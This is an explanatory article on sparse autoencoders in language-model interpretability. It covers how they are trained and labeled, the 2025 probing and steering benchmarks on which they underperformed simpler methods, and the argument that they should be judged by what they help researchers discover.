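# The basic-science defense of sparse autoencoders against task benchmarks

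## Sparse autoencoders and the dispute over how to judge them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into components people can interpret. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks produce their outputs. They drew great enthusiasm in 2023 and 2024, but in early 2025 they did worse than simpler methods on several practical tests, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on them. Researchers have since disagreed about how much those results matter, largely because they disagree about what SAEs are for.

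A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token's numbers separately. The MLP's units are called neurons. Researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

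### Why single neurons are hard to read

In language models, it is usually not possible to interpret a single neuron by collecting the texts that activate it and looking for what they have in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

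The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the model is supposed to represent, such as "this text is in Korean". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. This causes interference, since one feature switching on looks like its neighbours switching on slightly, but rare features are seldom active together. Larger spaces have far more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions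 n, while only n directions can be exactly perpendicular. If language models also use superposition, their features lie along directions that involve many neurons, and any one neuron takes part in many features. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks.

Superposition may not be the only cause of mixed neurons, which respond to more than one context. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found mixed neurons. They explain this with an example of four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own distinct token. If a model's single neuron fires only on A, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. The team stopped trying to build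 a model whose neurons each respond to one thing, and instead decomposed an ordinary model after training.

Researchers hoped that if each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, an algorithm that recovers the set would return components that each have a single meaning. The learned set is called a dictionary, a word researchers also use for the whole family of methods. Each component is called a latent and has a direction in activation space and a strength on each token.

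Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that what the SAE learned matches features of the model. A latent may or may not match one, and nobody has a list of the true features to check it against. Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition of a feature. They considered "any function of the input" and "any property humans understand", and leaned towards properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

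### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent. The list z is much longer than x. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents, though they did most of their analysis on a run with 4,096, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

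loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the strengths, and it pushes most of the strengths to zero.

A small case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Take an activation with four entries, x = (3.1, 5.0, 2.2, 0.9), a dictionary of eight latents, and offsets of zero. The encoder gives five latents a strength of zero and the remaining three these values:

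| Latent | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3.0, 4.0, 0, 0) |
| quotation | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0) |
| end of sentence | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | | | (3.0, 5.2, 2.2, 0.8) |

The reconstruction is off by (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.1), a squared error of 0.06. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (5 + 2 + 1) = 0.8, so the loss is 0.86. Activating a fourth latent at strength 0.2 would add 0.02 to the penalty, so it would lower the loss only if it reduced the squared error by more than 0.02. A higher λ therefore gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

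Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. With k = 3, the loss in the example is 0.06. TopK lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly. It also avoids a side effect of the penalty, which shrinks every strength towards zero, even for latents that should be active.

A low reconstruction loss does not prove that a dictionary is good. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, note that without a sparsity term an SAE could reconstruct its input without separating anything. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active latent per token, which could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure. Real dictionaries also lose information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the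 reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory. The lack of such a metric is a large part of why people can still argue about how to evaluate SAEs.

### How a latent gets its label

Training does not label a latent, so someone has to look at the texts on which it is most active and guess what they share. Bricken and colleagues did this for a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script, then checked the guess with a rule based on Unicode characters. Arabic script accounted for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 25% where the latent was weakly active and 98% where it was strongly active. When they subtracted the latent's contribution from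 the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The subtraction is important because SAE training doesn't use what the model does with an activation afterwards, so the SAE could in principle learn a pattern in the data that the model ignores.

Nobody can write explanations for a million latents by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses another language model to write them. The pipeline runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and its SAE and, for each latent, picks 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it fires. It then shows the passages to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed, and asks for a short explanation. One latent fired in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its explanation described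 prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. Explanations written from only the strongest examples tend to be specific but miss the weaker cases, while those written from examples across the whole range can be too vague to be informative.

Automatic interpretation also needs a score, since the explainer will produce a label for any latent. In the older method, simulation, a language model uses the label to predict the latent's strength on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. This method can give imprecise labels high scores. Gao and colleagues cite a component that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, a model is given the label and a mix of passages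 and picks out those that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks correctly show where the latent is active. A label that identifies the right words but omits their context can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection.

These methods describe what activates a latent, but some latents are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that had no simple pattern in its inputs but made the model produce words about reputation. For such cases, they devised a score that measures how much the probability a language model assigns to the latent's label rises when the model is given text generated with the latent turned up.

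### Transcoders, probes and steering

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to predict a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method to trace computation through MLPs. With SAEs, a latent before the MLP affects one after it through many neurons, and the connection changes with the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the product of the earlier latent's strength on that token and the overlap between its output direction and the later latent's input direction. After training, that overlap is fixed for all inputs. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE, so transcoder latents did not seem harder to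 interpret. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes cross-layer transcoders, which also predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations with labelled examples. To detect harmful requests, for instance, they collect harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations, and fit one weight per dimension so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. A probe that may use every dimension is called dense. Researchers can also train a probe on an SAE's latents, and a sparse probe of this kind uses only one or a few of them. A probe requires a concept that someone has already named and labelled, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without labels.

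Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. The direction can come from an SAE latent or, without an SAE, from labelled examples. Bricken and colleagues gave their small model a string of counting numbers, held the Arabic latent at its highest observed strength and sampled the continuation. In tests like this, the output matched the latent's label. The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's 2024 "Golden Gate" version of Claude, which kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened the corresponding latent.

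### From enthusiasm to dispute

*Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023, the same year as similar work by Cunningham and colleagues. In a blinded test, one of its authors rated how interpretable neurons and latents were, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess at its meaning, and the median latent scored 12. The paper already included practical control among its goals. It said a good decomposition would let researchers monitor a model for a given feature and change its behaviour predictably, as well as show what a network has learned.

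The next year, researchers focused on scaling SAEs to larger models. Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling as one of its two main SAE goals in a progress update. Later studies compared SAEs with simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on classification, and Wu and colleagues compared methods of steering. The simpler methods did better in both studies. At DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that dense linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent, and announced that the team would deprioritise fundamental SAE research. They still expected SAEs to help with exploratory debugging, but suspected that the field had overinvested in them.

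In March 2025 Anthropic published its attribution-graph papers, which encouraged SAE enthusiasts. An attribution graph is a diagram showing which latents influenced other latents and the output on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used these graphs to describe how a Claude model does tasks such as addition and completing a poem, and it did not set classifier scores as a target. The blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* called the turn against SAEs an overcorrection, though it conceded that SAEs had not helped its author's research.

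Two standards of success have competed since. Smith and colleagues want SAEs to help with a downstream task that can be stated "without making any reference to interpretability", because nobody can compare latents with the true features to check them directly. They argue that if SAEs will one day help to catch a deceptive model, they should already perform nearly as well as a well-built competing method on something simpler. They therefore chose detecting harmful intent as a proxy task, an objective test on which success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reaches a similar position from experience with the classification study, where promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

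The rival standard is what researchers learn about the model. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that understanding networks was the goal and decomposition "simply a means to this end". Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that the negative results all come from tasks where someone specifies the concept in advance, while the successes come from finding concepts nobody had specified. The two standards overlap. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal, so by their definition a discovery also has to pass a test.

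The basic-science defense is the claim that researchers should judge SAEs and related dictionaries by what they reveal about how models work rather than by their scores on downstream tasks. On this view, a dictionary that detects a known concept less well than a linear probe can still be worth having if it reveals a mechanism that nobody knew to look for.

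## The classification and steering tests that sparse autoencoders lost

Judging the basic-science defense requires knowing how badly SAEs did, and why. DeepMind's team, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, each compared SAEs with other methods in early 2025. All three comparisons relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that DeepMind had released for its open Gemma 2 models, so their results are less independent of each other than they look.

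### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do better when the test data differ from the training data. A dense probe can pick up any pattern that separates the two groups of training examples, including accidental ones that don't hold elsewhere. If latents match real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should select the relevant ones and generalize better to unfamiliar prompts.

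The team tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to tell whether a user's request was harmful, regardless of whether the model would comply. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. These last examples came from other datasets and included unfamiliar ways of disguising harmful requests, and harmless requests that looked harmful. Before the final runs, the team had used latents to find and remove formatting quirks that revealed the answer, which probably helped the dense probe too.

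The team scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The size of the drop is unclear because the team calls it distinct in its summary but describes a small remaining gap for probes with five or more latents in its detailed discussion.

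One possible explanation was that Gemma Scope's SAEs lacked latents specific to conversation, because they had been trained on pretraining-style text with no replies written by the chat model. The team trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data did about as well.

The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions to test whether the information survives the SAE at all, regardless of how many latents a probe would need. Switching from activations to reconstructions lowered AUROC by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 out of distribution, or 0.039 with the chat-trained SAE. The 0.048 drop, from 0.999 to about 0.951, means the probe misorders about one pair in 20 instead of about one in 1,000.

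An SAE can lose a concept in this way and still have a good reconstruction score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activations have 100 units of variance and a single direction with 2 of those units separates harmful from harmless requests. Half of the requests are harmful and sit at +√2 along this direction, and the other half sit at −√2. A probe that reads only this direction gets every pair right. If a dictionary explains 95 units, its reconstruction loss is the same whichever 5 are missing. If the missing units include the 2 that matter, every reconstruction has the same value along the harmful direction, and a probe on the reconstructions scores 0.5 unless other directions happen to carry the same information. A dictionary that explained only 90 units but kept those 2 would have a worse reconstruction score and do far better on the task. Sparsity adds to the problem, because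 when only k latents can be active on a token, a latent that removes 3 units of error displaces one that removes 2.

DeepMind's SAEs had not erased this much information about harmful intent. Perhaps other directions could substitute for the missing information on familiar prompts but not on shifted ones, though the experiment doesn't show this directly. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the weaker sparse probes and guess that several are true at once. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the dictionary may lack some of the latents it needs, or accidental patterns may have latents as clean as those for real patterns, in which case training a sparse probe wouldn't favor the real ones.

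The team found these results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify changing course. It also cited SAE failures in classification (Kantamneni and colleagues), steering (Wu and colleagues) and unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model (Farrell and colleagues). Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The few successes against clear baselines came mostly from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions. The team therefore deprioritised fundamental SAE research "for the moment" and turned to comparing related models, studying models built to deceive, and interpreting reasoning models. It said it might return if someone made real progress on the core problems.

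### A comparison over 113 datasets

Harmful intent may have been a bad task for SAEs, so it is useful to test them on many tasks. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no datasets. In one, the probe has to tell whether a headline ran on the front page, and in another, whether one statement follows logically from another. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the team repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs. For each SAE probe, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

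The researchers wanted to know what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best ordinary method and recorded its test score, then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. This "quiver of arrows" procedure prevents a researcher from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test set.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected no gain here, since an SAE loses information and a dense probe has enough data to learn from. They had more hope for four harder conditions:

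- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Shifted data:** test prompts that differ from the training prompts, on eight datasets.

Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in the first two conditions at any setting. In the other two, validation data don't reliably predict test performance, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

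One failure under shifted data is easy to trace to a single latent, which was automatically labeled "mentions of living rooms". It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. When they tested the phrase in 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English and not active at all on the French. The label described the examples correctly but did not indicate this limit. Removing latents whose labels looked irrelevant to the task raised the shifted score by 0.024 on the living-room dataset and by 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered the scores.

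Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single biology dataset, using each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, and SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When they used the highest strength across the prompt, on 60 of their datasets, the win rate rose to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only one token. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a baseline that could learn which tokens to attend to and let both kinds of probe use either one token or many.

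Newer SAE designs did not clearly improve results. The team tested eight, published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that was not statistically significant. In a companion post, the two lead authors point to similar results from SAEBench, a suite of tests that Karvonen and colleagues built for comparing SAEs. It covers abilities such as unlearning and separating related facts, as well as how well automatic labels predict a latent's activity. On most of its downstream tasks, newer designs were not consistently better, even though they reconstructed activations more accurately at the same sparsity, which had been the goal of much SAE research.

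### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to treating probing experiments as a test of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents with nothing missing, a sparse probe on those latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. He thought the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

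The algebra gives him some support. With a perfect reconstruction, x = Dz + b, and a dense probe with weights w computes

w·x = Σᵢ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b

where zᵢ is the strength of latent i and dᵢ is its direction. The dense probe therefore already draws on every active latent. A sparse probe draws on a few, and its main hope of doing better is to leave out misleading ones. Suppose "harmful" covers 20 equally common kinds of request, from fraud to weapons, and a perfect dictionary has one latent for each kind. A five-latent probe catches a quarter of the harmful prompts and scores the rest the same as harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. A dense probe can respond to all 20 directions and get close to 1. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that a basis of "true" model representations might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

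Marks's objection does not apply to the probes on reconstructions. If the reconstructions lost nothing, a dense probe would do equally well on them and on the activations, but DeepMind's did 0.048 worse on the reconstructions. That is direct evidence against those particular SAEs. The living-room latent is weaker evidence, because a model might really have a separate feature for the English phrase.

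A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that it would have been fine for the SAEs to come a close second, but that a large gap suggested they had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent "isn't a true concept" in the model or because the SAEs were bad. Both explanations are a problem for practical use, since people need to detect harmful requests whatever features the model has, but only the second would count against the basic-science defense. If the model has no single feature for harmful intent, an accurate dictionary should not contain one, and the dense probe may be adding up many other concepts.

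Another participant in the same discussion imagined that the model has its own concept, which correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as people define it. A benchmark built from human labels would favour the human concept, but someone who wants to understand the model needs the model's version. The main limit of the probing tests is that they cannot show whether the latents match the model's own features, because they measure how easily a classifier can read off a concept that people have already named and labelled.

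The discussion also produced two ideas for better tests. One was to use latents to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. The other, from Marks, was to have a person read the latents' labels and decide which latents a classifier may use. He had earlier used this method to remove gender bias from a classifier, although he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well on that task. He also granted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation probably had "a big update to make".

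### AxBench

Steering, unlike probing, tests whether a direction affects what the model does. Wu and colleagues tested detection and steering on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent meant to represent it. For each concept, a language model wrote positive training examples and harder test passages, some of which used related words in a different sense.

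For steering, the researchers asked the model to follow ordinary instructions while they pushed its activations towards the concept. A judge model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, staying relevant to the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

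The baselines included difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and ReFT-r1, the team's own method, which uses labelled data to learn one direction for both detection and steering. They also included plain prompting and LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. These are the average scores:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
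|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent matched by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from the labels. Choosing a latent with the training data instead of the labels raised the same SAEs' score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results at least partly to automatic labelling, which tends to produce labels about particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But 0.917 is barely better than the score of a classifier that counts words and doesn't use the model's activations. The higher score is therefore weak evidence for the SAEs, and it suggests that vocabulary alone is enough to get most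 of the answers in this test.

Choosing latents that detected concepts better did not improve steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe, among the best detectors, steered worse than the SAEs and won only 43% of comparisons with them. Difference in means therefore outperformed SAEs at both tasks, but linear probes did so only at detection. A direction that detects a concept well may be a poor one for producing it.

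### Choosing latents by what they do

Most later work on SAE steering has tried to choose better latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to a pattern in the input from latents that push the model towards particular outputs. To find the second kind, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours, strongly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much this promotes those tokens. This measure, the output score, needs no labelled data. One latent that fired on the word "primary" had an output score close to zero, and amplifying it enough made the model repeat "school" over and over. A latent with a score of 0.81 produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Latents that score highly on both input and output are rare, and high output scores occur mainly in later layers.

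Arad and colleagues then removed latents with low output scores and reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B. They report a nearly threefold improvement over the original SAE results:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, from Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without filtering, from Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with output score of at least 0.1, from Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
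| ReFT-r1, from Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, from Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering explains only part of the improvement. Arad and colleagues used a different judge model and sample of instructions, and their SAEs scored well above the original ones even before filtering. Within their experiment, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They did not rerun the other methods under the new conditions. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the baselines were scored on all concepts. The results are good evidence that some latents steer much better than others, but weaker evidence that SAEs have caught up with supervised methods.

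In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They ran the posts through Gemma 2 9B and matched latents to the tags. They then discarded rare tags and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

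This comparison also favors SAEs, because all 50 concepts have a good latent, while the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also improved when the researchers switched to the simpler forum tags, so LoRA might have too. Still, removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which suggests that bad labels caused much of the poor steering in AxBench. Well-chosen latents can probably steer about as well as LoRA on the concepts they cover, and prompting works better than either. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

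*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour does not give the best possible steering. SAEs often split one concept among several latents, and latents whose directions resemble that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, so adding them could help. But choosing latents with a probe would give up some of the independence from labelled data that made SAEs attractive.

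A poor steering score would cast doubt on the readings of an SAE's latents if readable latents were also the ones that steered well. To test this link, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how well automatic labels predicted each SAE's activity and how well its latents steered. The rank correlation between the two was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs and disappeared in those with many active latents. The researchers then selected latents by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores were on average 52.5% higher than with Arad and colleagues' criterion, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero among the selected latents.

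Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, offer a reason why a latent might be readable and matter to the model but still steer badly. They removed each latent they tested from Gemma 2 2B's activations in many contexts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. Few latents had one consistent effect. The effects of latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often varied along a few directions. The effects of latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt, or in applying a rule stated there, scattered widely.

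A latent that helps with copying should behave this way, since it should promote whichever word the prompt calls for. The evidence for such latents is still thin, with only four or five identified per SAE in the simplest copying task. But if they are common, a test like AxBench will miss them, because it checks the output for one named concept, and a latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "chair" in the next doesn't produce a single concept.

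## The argument for judging them by what they discover

Defenders of SAEs mostly accept the results of the detection and steering tests but dispute what follows from them. Their argument has three premises:

1. The purpose of a dictionary is to help researchers find out how models work.
2. Scores on detection and steering are poor evidence of whether a dictionary does this.
3. Dictionaries have led researchers to true findings about models that would have been hard to reach otherwise.

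They conclude that researchers should judge dictionaries by those findings and not by the scores.

Not everyone shares the purpose in premise 1, and even Bricken and colleagues also hoped for monitoring and control. The argument depends most on premise 3. Without it, the argument shows only that critics ran the wrong tests, which is not a reason to use an SAE.

The strongest form of premise 2 is that task scores are irrelevant. This is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's results with probes on reconstructions. If a dictionary drops information about harmful intent, an explanation of the model built from it could miss that information too.

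A more moderate version of the argument is that the scores test a different claim from the one defenders make. A detection test measures how well a dictionary represents a concept chosen in advance, while defenders claim that dictionaries reveal concepts nobody had chosen to look for. A dictionary could be bad at detection but good at discovery, though someone still has to show that it is good at discovery.

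In the weakest version of the argument, the benchmark scores count against SAEs, but the discoveries count for more. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team comes close to this view. He counts it against SAEs that linear probes detect harmful intent better, but he thinks most of the interesting uses of SAEs are in discovery and generating hypotheses. He leans towards making those uses the field's central focus, though he sees good arguments on both sides. Anyone who takes this view has to compare the discoveries with what other methods could have found for the same effort.

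### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues defend the moderate version in their ICML 2026 position paper. They sort uses of SAEs by whether the concept is an input or an output. In a detection test, the researcher supplies the concept and asks, for instance, whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In a steering test, the researcher supplies "sycophantic" or "the Golden Gate Bridge" and tries to make the model produce it. In the tasks where SAEs have done well, the researcher has no concept yet, only a question, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. The dictionary supplies candidate answers.

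An "unknown" concept here can be a familiar one whose relevance researchers haven't recognized. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. An SAE can therefore succeed by helping researchers pick the relevant concept out of a very large number, even if it doesn't teach them a new one.

Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the information that SAEs discard and to models' training in following prompts. But neither full activations nor a model trained to follow prompts helps someone who doesn't yet know what to probe or prompt for. An SAE gives that person a list of latents short enough to search and varied enough to contain surprises. The latents also need to be precise. If a latent for rabbits fired on every animal, nobody could use it to tell whether a model had chosen the word "rabbit" in advance.

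They also argue that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. Suppose a latent for surprise fires on only half of the headlines that express surprise. It is a poor detector, but it may still be good enough to suggest a hypothesis. Someone can read its label, have people or a language model mark every headline for surprise, and test whether the marked ones get more clicks. That test doesn't use the SAE, so it can show that a hypothesis is wrong.

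This check has two limits. It applies only to what the dictionary found, so a dictionary that lacks half of the relevant concepts could pass every time. It also works better for questions about texts than for questions about models. Peng and colleagues say it is easy to check whether a supposed addition latent is active during addition, but activity alone doesn't show that the model uses the latent. Showing this takes an experiment on the model, such as changing the activation and seeing whether the answer changes. If the researcher makes the change along the latent's direction, the experiment still depends on the dictionary.

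Peng and colleagues acknowledge two alternative views in their position paper. Some researchers may think that the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts, in which case the argument gives them no reason to work on SAEs. Peng and colleagues answer with a list of open questions about unknown concepts, such as which symptoms in medical records predict outcomes and which features AI decision tools rely on. Other researchers may find the division between known and unknown concepts too sharp. Peng and colleagues agree that SAEs may turn out to be useful for known concepts too, and cite Arad and colleagues' steering results. The disagreement about priorities is more serious, because no experiment on SAEs can settle which problems matter most.

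### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

The best quantitative evidence for the position comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The same five people wrote both papers. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts with a collection of texts and an outcome, such as how many clicks each one got. It trains an SAE on embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. It then selects the latents that best predict the outcome and has a language model label them, and each label becomes a hypothesis.

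They tried it on three datasets. Headlines contains pairs of headlines for the same article, which the website Upworthy had shown to users at random. Yelp contains restaurant reviews with star ratings, and Congress contains speeches by Republicans and Democrats. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. A language model then marked texts that the methods had not seen, and the researchers counted how many hypotheses still predicted the outcome when all 20 were in the same regression:

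| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam (labels the neurons of a network trained on the outcome) | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic (groups embeddings into topics) | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC (asks a language model for hypotheses) | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Movva and colleagues also checked whether the findings were new. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases that distinguish the two parties' speeches. In a larger run on Congress, 33 of 100 SAE hypotheses were significant, and 28 remained so after the researchers controlled for those phrases. The SAE hypotheses could also be more informative than the phrases. The earlier study linked "oil companies" to Democrats, while the corresponding hypothesis specified criticism of oil companies. On Headlines, all 15 significant hypotheses remained so after the researchers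 controlled for five that Batista and Ross had produced with a language model.

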